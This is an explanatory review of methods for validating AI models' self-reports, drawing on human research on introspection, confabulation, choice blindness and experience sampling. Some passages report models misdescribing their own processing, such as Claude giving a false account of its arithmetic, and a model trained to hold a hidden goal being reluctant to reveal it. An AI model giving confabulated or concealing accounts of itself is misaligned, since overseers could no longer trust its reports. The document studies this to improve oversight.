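# Validating AI self-reports with methods from research on human introspection

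## Self-reports, introspection and confabulation

A self-report is a statement that a person or an AI model makes about its own states, goals, reasons or dispositions. Psychologists have used self-reports, and argued about them, since the first psychology laboratories opened in the nineteenth century. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, now also produce them. A user who asks a model why it gave an answer, or what it would do in a given situation, will usually get a fluent first-person reply. The reply may be false, and even a true reply reveals little about the model if it is true by luck or only because the training text contained it.

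People give fluent, false explanations of themselves as well. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres, to relieve severe epilepsy. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, and after this operation a word flashed on the left side of the visual field reaches only the right hemisphere. One patient could read with his right hemisphere, so Gazzaniga could show it a written command that the left hemisphere never received, then ask the patient aloud why he had obeyed. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, recount that when the command was "stand up", the patient explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

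*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar error in a model's account of its own arithmetic. The researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly, which together gave 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums directly, without such a guide.

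Researchers could detect both errors because they had a separate record of what had happened. Gazzaniga knew what the command was because he had chosen it himself. Anthropic's record is weaker because, as the company says, its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

### What counts as introspection, and what as confabulation

The definition of *introspection* is contested. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives three minimum conditions: the process must produce judgements about mental states, only about one's own mind, and only about what is happening now or has just happened. Seeing your own angry face in a mirror does not count. Many philosophers add other conditions, such as that the process be direct, or that it detect a state that existed before anyone looked for it.

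Researchers have mostly defined introspection in language models in terms of cause and effect. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds two conditions. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can reread, and the model must register the state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is about to write "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the stimulation makes that the next word. The report is accurate and the state caused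 it, but it fails the last condition because the model did not register the state before writing the word.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the same point with a simpler example, a rule that prints a tampering alert whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be reliable, and its alerts would depend on the state in question, but nobody would say it monitors itself. They therefore require that the report come from a representation *about* the underlying state. Robert Long surveys this literature in *Internal experience machines* (2026). He sees no consensus on the term and doubts that any single definition is best. In its simplest form, introspection means producing a self-report by a process that depends on the state reported, and the definitions all share this requirement.

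A *confabulation* is a false or ungrounded account of oneself, given without intent to deceive. Clinicians use the word for a symptom of memory disorders. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. Asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted. Both answers were false, but he believed them. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation as unsupported by the relevant evidence rather than as false, because someone with no access to the evidence can still be right by accident. A deceiver, unlike a confabulator, asserts what he believes to be false or baseless.

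### How a language model comes to describe itself

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of *layers*. Each layer adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every new piece of text, and researchers with access to the model can record or alter them. The model uses the activations from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the pick is.

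Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. *Post-training* turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, typically using examples of good replies and feedback on which replies people prefer. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it in post-training, and experimenters use it to give a model a habit they know about in advance. Many models also write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer.

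A language model's training text is full of people describing how they thought, felt and decided, so the model can produce plausible self-descriptions without drawing on any fact about its own processing. Lindsey calls such text a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and in the last it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, likewise attributes unreliable self-explanations to training that aims at fluent, knowledgeable text rather than faithful introspective reports. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that post-training is the stage at which first-person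 talk about being an AI becomes the default.

None of this proves that models cannot introspect. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a system able to mimic introspection might also be able to introspect. But a convincing tone is not evidence of introspection, because the training would produce that tone whether or not the model introspects.

### Reports of content, causes and dispositions

Self-reports can describe present content ("I was picturing a red car"), a cause ("I chose it for the colour") or a standing disposition, which is a pattern in what the speaker would do across many situations ("I prefer safe options"). The evidence on human accuracy differs a good deal between these three types.

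Reports of content sometimes hold up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1978 experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, who showed people pairs of letters, asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order, and then asked how they had decided. Some reported running through the alphabet ("LMNO" for the pair MO), and the longer the run they reported, the longer they had taken to answer. Others reported that the answer came automatically, and they had answered quickly no matter how far apart the letters were. People do less well at noticing that their minds have wandered, and young children make gross errors about what they were thinking a moment ago.

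The causes of a choice are harder to know. To know that the colour influenced your choice, you would have to know what you would have chosen had the colour been different, and you can't find that out by attending to the present moment. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiments did most to discredit people's accounts of causes, still accepted that people know their own attitudes and sensations with "near certainty".

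Reports of causes are also ambiguous, as Bortolotti shows with three imaginary shoppers. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explains that it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto chose it because of its position, so his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so her answer is not a causal report. A model asked "why did you do that?" could likewise either explain what caused its behavior or justify it.

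Most philosophers deny that people can introspect dispositions such as character traits in the way they introspect a pain or a thought, and psychologists have found that people sometimes judge their own traits poorly. People learn about their traits largely from their past behaviour. Lindsey and some others therefore use "self-modelling" for a model's correct predictions of its own behaviour, and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

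When a model reports its goals or reasoning, it is mostly making claims about dispositions and causes. Having a goal largely means being disposed to pursue it in many different settings, and an account of one's reasoning is a claim about what produced the answer. So the self-reports that developers would most like to trust are of the kinds that are less credible even when humans make them.

### Four questions to ask of a self-report

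A self-report is *accurate* if it matches the fact it describes, and *grounded* if a change in the speaker's state would have changed the report. It shows *privileged access* if it draws on information about the speaker that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. It is *sincere* if the speaker takes it to be true.

A self-report can be accurate but ungrounded. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such systems). This is true, but the model learned to say it in training and does so without inspecting its own architecture. A system of a different design with the same training would presumably give the same description.

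A self-report can be grounded in the state it describes without involving privileged access. Someone who learns from a mirror that he is angry holds a belief that depends on his anger, but anyone else in the room could have formed the same belief. Comșa and Shanahan describe a similar case in a language model. They set Gemini's temperature low and asked it to estimate the setting, and it answered "relatively low", citing the consistency and focus of its recent replies. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the estimate. It fails Lindsey's definition because the temperature influenced the estimate through the model's own output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives further reason for doubt. A different model that sees the same prompt and text can infer the temperature just as well, and a model that has to write a "crazy"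 sentence tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting. The second result also counts against the report's grounding, since the report seems to depend heavily on the wording of the request.

Reports of dispositions show the same gap. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of how they would behave predicted the behaviour of other models nearly as well as their own. Such a description may be roughly right, but it portrays AI assistants in general. Whether models have privileged access to anything is an open question, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes the results so far as mixed.

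Sincerity is independent of the other three. Gazzaniga's patient was sincere but wrong, and a liar may be well informed. Asking whether a model is sincere presupposes that someone can tell what it takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, infers a model's belief from the consistency of its answers. It then scores honesty as the match between statement and belief, and accuracy as the match between belief and fact. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Anthropic once trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal and found it reluctant to reveal the goal when asked. A model that is reluctant in this way could be withholding something or could have no access to what it is being asked about, and researchers could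 not tell which from the transcript alone.

### The ground truth problem

Scoring a self-report for accuracy requires *ground truth*, an independent record of the fact being reported. But people most want self-reports where no such record exists. For example, a developer who could read a model's goals directly from its activations would have little reason to ask the model about them.

Human self-reports are also hard to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no measure of attitudes that philosophers generally treat as overriding a person's own word, and no physiological marker of pain has that authority in medicine. John Locke thought he could picture a triangle that was neither equilateral nor scalene "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley could form no such image and suspected that Locke was mistaken about his own mind. Hurlburt and Heavey (2004),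 in *To Beep or Not To Beep*, infer that one of them must have been wrong. That does not quite follow, since their imagery may have differed, but nobody had a record that could settle the question.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest AI agent, even if the feedback is flawless. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers see the same measurements and reward correct answers, but neither they nor the model observe whether the sun was shining. When asked about sunshine, an honest model gives its own best estimate, while another possible model gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. Both models earn the same reward on every question the developers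 can check, so the feedback cannot favour one over the other, and their answers may differ only on questions that nobody can check.

The theorem concerns beliefs about the outside world, but the argument seems to carry over to self-reports because developers cannot directly observe a model's goals either. The argument rules out only a guarantee that training will work, so training may still work often. It also does not cover methods that examine the model's internals.

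One way round the problem is to create the fact before asking about it, as Gazzaniga did when he chose the command. Experimenters can fine-tune a preference into a model, or use *concept injection*, in which they add a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for some concept to the model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Another way is to start with questions whose answers can be checked. In 2023, Long and Ethan Perez proposed training models on such questions about themselves, in the hope that the skill would extend to questions without ground truth. Long leaves open whether it will, and *Strangers to Themselves* gives some reason for pessimism, because the gains from such training were limited to the type of question and the families of items used in it. Experiments that create the fact also depend on generalization. Lindsey concedes that injection puts a model in a situation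 unlike any it meets in training or ordinary use, so success there may be weak evidence about its everyday reports.

### A short history of introspection in psychology

Psychologists ran into the ground truth problem early. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, reportedly disregarded observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual for his American students. Their generation reached lasting agreement on matters such as the faintest stimulus a person can detect. On others, most famously whether thought can occur without images, the laboratories contradicted one another and had no outside record to check against. In 1913 John Watson proposed that psychology study only observable stimuli and responses, and the behaviourists who followed him, as LeDoux and colleagues put it, "essentially banned subjective experience"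 from experimental psychology for much of the next forty years. Some psychologists used introspective methods throughout, so Hurlburt and Heavey go too far when they write of a banishment lasting nearly a century, but many perception researchers began asking people what was on the screen instead of what they experienced. The cognitive psychologists who displaced behaviourism from the 1950s studied the mind again but still distrusted introspection, and in 1977 Nisbett and Wilson provided the best-known experimental support for that distrust. Verbal reports came back under tighter rules. In the 1980s Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued for having people think aloud while they solve a problem, or report immediately afterwards. They built a model of how such reports arise and, as Von Eckhardt (2017) explains in *Introspection, psychology of*, used it to work out when the reports are reliable.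 Other researchers sent people home with beepers that went off at unpredictable moments, and asked what had been in their minds just before the sound.

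## Experiments that exposed confident false explanations in people

By the mid-1970s several cognitive psychologists had written that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, pointed out that these psychologists had cited data on perception and memory but none on complex judgements or choices. People readily admit that they don't know how they perceive or remember things. Someone who has just recalled his mother's maiden name, for example, will usually say that it simply came to him. But if he is asked why he took a job or why he likes someone, he will have an answer. To find out where such answers come from, Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed one thing about a situation, measured its effect on behaviour and then asked people to explain what they had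 done. They also added several small experiments of their own.

### Four experiments with a known cause

In the best-known of these experiments, shoppers took part in what they thought was a consumer survey. One group of 378 looked at four different nightgowns, and another group of 52 looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which item was of the best quality, and why. People strongly favoured the rightmost item, choosing the rightmost stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Position didn't seem like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings in the way that knit, weave and sheerness did. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices through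 the smell of the clothes.

In a 1966 experiment, Nisbett and Schachter gave participants electric shocks of increasing strength. They first gave some participants a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are the usual symptoms of receiving a shock. The researchers expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate more shock. They took four times as much current as people who had only the shock to blame. When asked why he had taken more than average, a typical participant said that he used to build radios when he was 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically thought that it might well be true of other people, but not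 of themselves. The experimenters could not observe whether participants had reasoned as the hypothesis proposed, and they may not have. But the instructions about the pill did change how much shock people took, and hardly anyone gave them as a reason.

In a 1931 experiment, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked participants to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Once a participant was stuck, Maier wandered about the room and casually set a cord moving, and the participant typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most gave explanations like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing.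 For some participants, Maier first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

In the word-priming study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Nisbett and Wilson expected, for example, that students who had learned "ocean-moon" would be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues they tested made the target word more frequent, on average raising it from 10% to 20% of answers. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. To check this, Nisbett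 and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some target words to 244% for others, so the students who reported an influence were probably guessing too.

People also named causes that had made no difference. In one study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, but some received a version without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage did not detectably change how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran outside the room while an audience watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

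These studies do not show how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also said they had been bad at picking them, since most of the factors they expected to matter did not, and many they expected to be irrelevant did. Their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

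### The observer comparison

Participants who gave wrong explanations might have looked inward and misread what they found, or they might not have looked inward at all. To find out, Nisbett and Wilson compared their explanations with the guesses of outsiders, who read a description of an experiment and predicted what would affect people's behaviour in it. The outsiders knew nothing about any participant's mind, so if their guesses resembled the participants' explanations, there would be no need to suppose that the participants had used inner information either.

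The outsiders' guesses did resemble the participants' explanations. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants insisted that the other people had not influenced them, and outsiders who heard about the experiments predicted that bystanders would make no difference. In the word-priming study, the outsiders' guesses about which word pairs would work were positively correlated with the participants' reports, but both were slightly negatively correlated with the pairs' real effects.

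Nisbett and Bellows ran the most detailed comparison. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five factors: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. The experimenters calculated a factor's true effect by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. The outsiders never saw the file and answered only general questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite physically attractive would influence how much they liked her.

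| Judgement | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The outsiders' guesses about intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, but on the other three judgements the outsiders did about as badly as the readers.

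Readers and outsiders agreed even when they were wrong, which suggests that their answers had a shared source. If both had been right, their agreement would not have meant much, since people who know the truth agree however they came to know it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what usually causes what, in effect a folk psychology. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people, then on their account he has asked himself why people enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and perhaps checked that the guests were not people he disliked, which is the only step that uses private information.

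Folk theories are sometimes correct, so this account also explains accurate reports. Everyone learns that good credentials are a sign of intelligence, which is enough to explain the high correlations in the table's first row. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness: a person's report has to be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. In this report's terms, the test requires privileged access as well as accuracy. They also wanted to apply it to experts such as stockbrokers, who can describe with some accuracy how they weigh a company's figures but have also taken classes on how to do it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that a stockbroker's account of how his neighbour weighs the figures might predict his own decisions as well as his account of how he weighs them himself. Researchers have since run the same kind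 of comparison on language models.

For liking, sympathy and flexibility, though, the two groups tied, and both did very poorly. This shows that the readers did not report any useful inner information, but they may have had some and failed to use it. The correlations are also imprecise, because each seems to rest on just five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few points, a correlation of .14 is compatible with almost any true value.

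### Objections to the 1977 studies

All these experiments checked individuals' reports against differences between groups. If 20% of the students who learned a typical word pair gave the target word, and 10% of the other students gave it too, then about half of those who gave it in the first group would presumably have done so anyway. A student who said "Tide" because his mother used it may have been right, and nobody can tell which students were. Nisbett and Wilson accepted part of this, writing that their manipulations may often have been necessary but not sufficient causes, so people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. But position clearly changed some people's choice of stockings, and nearly everyone denied it, so some of the denials must have been false.

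In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that meant participants couldn't observe them. A woman who reads one version of the job applicant's file can't see how the average rating differs between versions. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both readers knew it, the averages might show no effect and no insight. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. The experiment by Nisbett and Bellows was the strongest support for the claim that people know no more about their own reasons than outsiders do, but when Smith and Miller reanalysed its data, they found "clear evidence" that participants did have access to their mental processes. They recommended that psychologists study the conditions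 under which people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

Smith and Miller also called the thesis unfalsifiable, and the criticism has some merit. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have access to their mental processes but accepted that they have access to contents such as sensations and plans. They accepted that the professor had pictured monkeys, but they considered the picture an intermediate result rather than the process that solved the problem. They also attributed any advantage people have over observers in explaining themselves to private knowledge of content. This makes it hard to say what result would count as evidence of access to a process.

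Other critics argue that the experimenters asked the wrong question. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, argues that introspection should be judged on whether people can observe a decision as they make it, whereas the shoppers had to say what caused theirs. That may be right about introspection, but it is little help to anyone who wants reliable reports of causes. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also fault the stocking study on at least one of their criteria. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers habitually held off on choosing the first items they saw. If so, the shoppers' choices depended on the order in which they looked at the stockings, and those who denied that position on the table mattered were partly right.

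People may also have said what seemed expected of them. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that such pressures also undermine the comparison with outside observers. If participants and observers both give the answer that sounds sensible, their answers will match whether or not the participants know what influenced them.

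Finally, researchers asked most of the questions after the event, though often only seconds later. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had not shown that people could never report accurately. They wrote that showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a process, telling them to attend to it, or coaching them in introspection.

### When to trust people who think aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) agreed that people often guess at their motives. In their model, people can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. When asked about anything else, they have to infer an answer. The shoppers had probably never thought about position, so they had nothing to remember when the interviewer asked about it.

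Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, people say aloud information that is already in words. At Level 2, they first put the information into words, as when describing a mental image. At Level 3, they must also select what to report, as a driver does when asked to call out every hazard, or work out something they would not normally notice, such as a motive. Ericsson and Simon argued that speaking aloud changes people's thinking only when the instructions call for information they would not otherwise attend to.

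This gives fairly definite conditions for a trustworthy report. People should say what they are thinking as they think it, without explaining or justifying it. If they have to report afterwards, they should do so immediately and describe only one occasion. People who are asked "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session are likely to piece together a general account from whatever they happen to recall. Practice also makes reports less trustworthy, because a familiar task becomes automatic and leaves fewer intermediate steps to report.

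They also suggested a way to check whether a report comes from memory. Someone asked whether he broke a problem into smaller goals can say yes without remembering anything. But if he immediately names a specific goal that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how he solved it, his answer is much harder to explain unless he remembers having that goal.

But a think-aloud report can meet all these conditions and still omit a cause. Someone solving Maier's problem could faithfully report every thought he had, including the monkeys, and never mention the moving cord. Ericsson and Simon's method gives good evidence about the thoughts a person had, but much weaker evidence that nothing else affected the result.

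### Choice blindness

Nearly thirty years later, a Swedish team found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

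Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% after including everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed something and could point to the photograph. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed.

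The reasons people gave after a swap were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Some reasons fitted only the face in their hand. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair can't have been the reason for that choice, so the researchers could show that a particular person's explanation was false. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her for her smile.

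Many reasons, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either photograph. On ordinary trials, people hold the photograph they chose, so researchers cannot tell true reasons from invented ones. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people's ordinary explanations are mostly confabulated as well, but they called this a "radical reading" of their results. The similarity between reports from ordinary and swapped trials does not establish that reading, but it does show that an explanation's confidence and detail are poor evidence that it is true.

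Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick in a supermarket with jam and tea. Shoppers compared two varieties and chose one. The researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, and the shoppers then tasted or smelled the wrong variety while explaining why they had chosen it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Researchers have since presented language models with altered versions of the models' own choices.

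It is less clear why people miss a swap. They may have forgotten what they chose. *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) uses the old idea that confabulation fills gaps in memory to explain why some participants give false reasons and others do not. Or they may have come to prefer the new face once they were holding it, in which case their reasons could be true of their present preference and false only of their original choice. Or they may remember their choice but have no reason to check, since people rarely have to guard against sleight of hand. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps if they had been looking for them.

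### A guided interview about the act of choosing

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could do better with help. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students, again with three swaps among 15 choices. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other swap, he put the photograph face down and conducted an *elicitation interview*, a method developed by Vermersch and now often called a micro-phenomenological interview.

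The interviewer first took the students back to one specific moment, asking them to hear his question again and to see the two photographs as they had first seen them. He looked for signs that they were reliving the moment rather than theorising about it, such as slower speech and looking away into empty space. Then he took them through the moment step by step with questions that did not suggest an answer. He asked "What happens after this?" or, once a student had mentioned looking at one of the faces, which part of it the student had looked at first. He asked "how" and never "why", because "why" invites justification. Whenever the students drifted into generalities, he brought them back to the moment, and he returned to it repeatedly for finer detail. They turned over the photograph only at the end.

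The students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. The paper reports 24 or 25 interviews, depending on the passage, and the 80% includes some doubtful cases, such as students who said they had noticed nothing but then picked out the swapped photograph. The figures fall to 17 of 25 (68%) with an interview and 9 of 48 (19%) without one if we count only students who reacted at once or who later identified the photograph clearly and spontaneously. The gap is large either way, even though the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes and gave the students much longer to forget.

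The students did not know which choices would lead to an interview and had spent no longer on those choices than on the others, so they probably had not paid more attention to the faces when choosing. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the interview's effect to repeated recall. On this view, the students already had a memory of their choice, but those who gave reasons in the usual way never consulted it because they were busy describing the photograph in front of them.

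The interviewer knew which photographs he had swapped. The researchers reply that he never suggested what a face looked like, and that recordings of the interviews allow others to check this. A more serious problem is that the two conditions differed in several ways. The interviewed students spent many minutes describing a face from memory with the photograph hidden, while the others talked for a minute or less with the wrong face in view. Hiding the photograph and asking what the chosen woman looked like might have worked just as well, but the experiment had no group to test this.

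Petitmengin and colleagues also argue that because the students remembered the moment of choice well enough to detect the swap, their descriptions of *how* they chose are reliable too. These descriptions were far richer than ordinary reasons, averaging 2,900 words against 208. Some students described laying one face over the other like tracing paper, and others imagined meeting the woman in the street. But detecting a swap only requires remembering which face you picked. You could do that and still be wrong about why you picked it, or invent a good deal when someone questions you for half an hour about a decision that took three seconds. The experiment is good evidence that guided recall improves people's memory of what they chose, but it leaves open whether it also improves their knowledge of what made them choose it. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest checking part of the descriptions by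 recording eye movements, to see whether a student who remembers starting with the face on the left really did.

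## Descriptive experience sampling and the dispute over it

Nisbett and Wilson left open whether interruption and coaching would make people's reports more accurate. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method that uses both, called *descriptive experience sampling* (DES). A beeper sounds at random moments of an ordinary day, and participants note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Interviewers then question them about those moments and train them to describe the next ones better.

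DES deals with reports of content, the type that Nisbett and Wilson considered fairly reliable. Hurlburt thinks people get these wrong too. Looking back on about fifty years of sampling, Hurlburt (2026), in *Participation in and Discussion of Descriptive Experience Sampling*, argues that most people are ignorant of important features of their inner experience, such as how often they talk to themselves, but that most can learn to describe single moments of it faithfully. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading critic of introspection, agrees that people are ignorant of such features but doubts whether they can learn to describe single moments faithfully.

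Hurlburt started with questionnaires. In 1973 he invented a portable beeper and had people rate their thoughts at each beep on scales such as "self-critical" or "about the future". When he asked what they had meant by a rating, they didn't really know, and different people understood the same scale differently. He came to accept an explanation from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Adults can teach a child to tell auburn from cerise by pointing at coloured things and correcting mistakes. They can't point at the child's moods, so they have to rely on outward signs such as crying, and the child's words for inner states stay imprecise. Hurlburt decided that larger samples and better statistics would not fix this. By the end of the 1970s he had dropped the questionnaires and was turning the follow-up conversations into a method of their own.

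### From the beep to the interview

Participants wear an earphone and carry a beeper that sounds at random intervals of up to an hour, so they need about three hours to collect six samples. Because the moments are random, participants can't choose ones that suit their picture of themselves. They also have to describe a particular moment rather than what they usually do. The signal is a sharp tone with only one meaning. Hurlburt argues that experience changes within fractions of a second, so a gradual vibration, or a phone alert that might be a message, would destroy the experience before the participant recognised the signal.

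Participants try to capture the last undisturbed moment before the beep. They are meant to leave out events from minutes earlier and their reaction to the beep, which beginners often describe. To limit errors of memory, they write notes immediately, because experience fades like a dream on waking, and are interviewed within 24 hours.

The interview always opens with much the same question. In *A complete, unabridged, "pre-registered" descriptive experience sampling investigation*, Krumm and Hurlburt (2021) word it as "What, if anything, was in your experience at the moment of the beep?" If the interviewer asked "What were you thinking?", participants might feel they had to come up with a thought. The words "if anything" allow them to say there was nothing. Interviewers try to keep their later questions just as neutral and not to introduce a category, such as images, that the participant has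 not raised.

The remaining steps deal with presuppositions. A *presupposition* is a prior belief about one's own mind that shapes a report, and to *bracket* it is to set it aside. People who believe that they think in words may report words at every beep without checking. Hurlburt compares presuppositions to delusions. He says that arguing against them is useless and that clever people are merely better at defending them. DES interviewers therefore ask about one concrete moment after another and let participants notice that the moments do not fit what they believed. Interviewers have presuppositions too, so two or more usually work together, in the hope that their blind spots differ. For the same reason, Hurlburt thinks introspection without a partner is close to impossible for most people.

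Participants repeat the cycle of sampling and interview on between 4 and 12 days. Each interview also trains them for the next day's sampling, and investigators usually discard the first day's samples as practice. They do not return to an old sample once the participant has become more skilled, because the participant was still unskilled when collecting it. DES interviewers leave a puzzling moment unresolved and wait for similar ones, whereas Petitmengin and colleagues kept returning to a single moment in their elicitation interview.

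### Testing a report of an inner voice

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Describing Inner Experience?*, interviewed a young college graduate they call Melanie. She was unpacking a commemorative chair from her university just before her first beep. An envelope taped to the bottom held a family tree for recording who would inherit the chair. She said she was thinking how funny it was to be planning this when the chair had just arrived.

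Hurlburt first made sure that Melanie meant the moment before the beep. Then he asked what this thinking was like, because people use the word "thinking" for different things, including inner speech, mental images and sensations in the chest. Melanie said it was a voice in her head, though not the voice she speaks with. He suggested that she had heard this voice rather than spoken in it, and she agreed. She had already mentioned hearing it, but he was still offering her an answer. When he asked for the exact words, she gave a sentence in the past tense. He asked whether the voice had used the past tense, and she said it had used the present and corrected the sentence.

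In his commentary, Hurlburt takes the slip as a sign that Melanie was probably not describing what had been in her experience. People are more likely to shift into the past tense when retelling a story than when repeating words they have just heard. He did not hold it against her, since this was her first beep and he was mainly teaching her what he would ask about next time.

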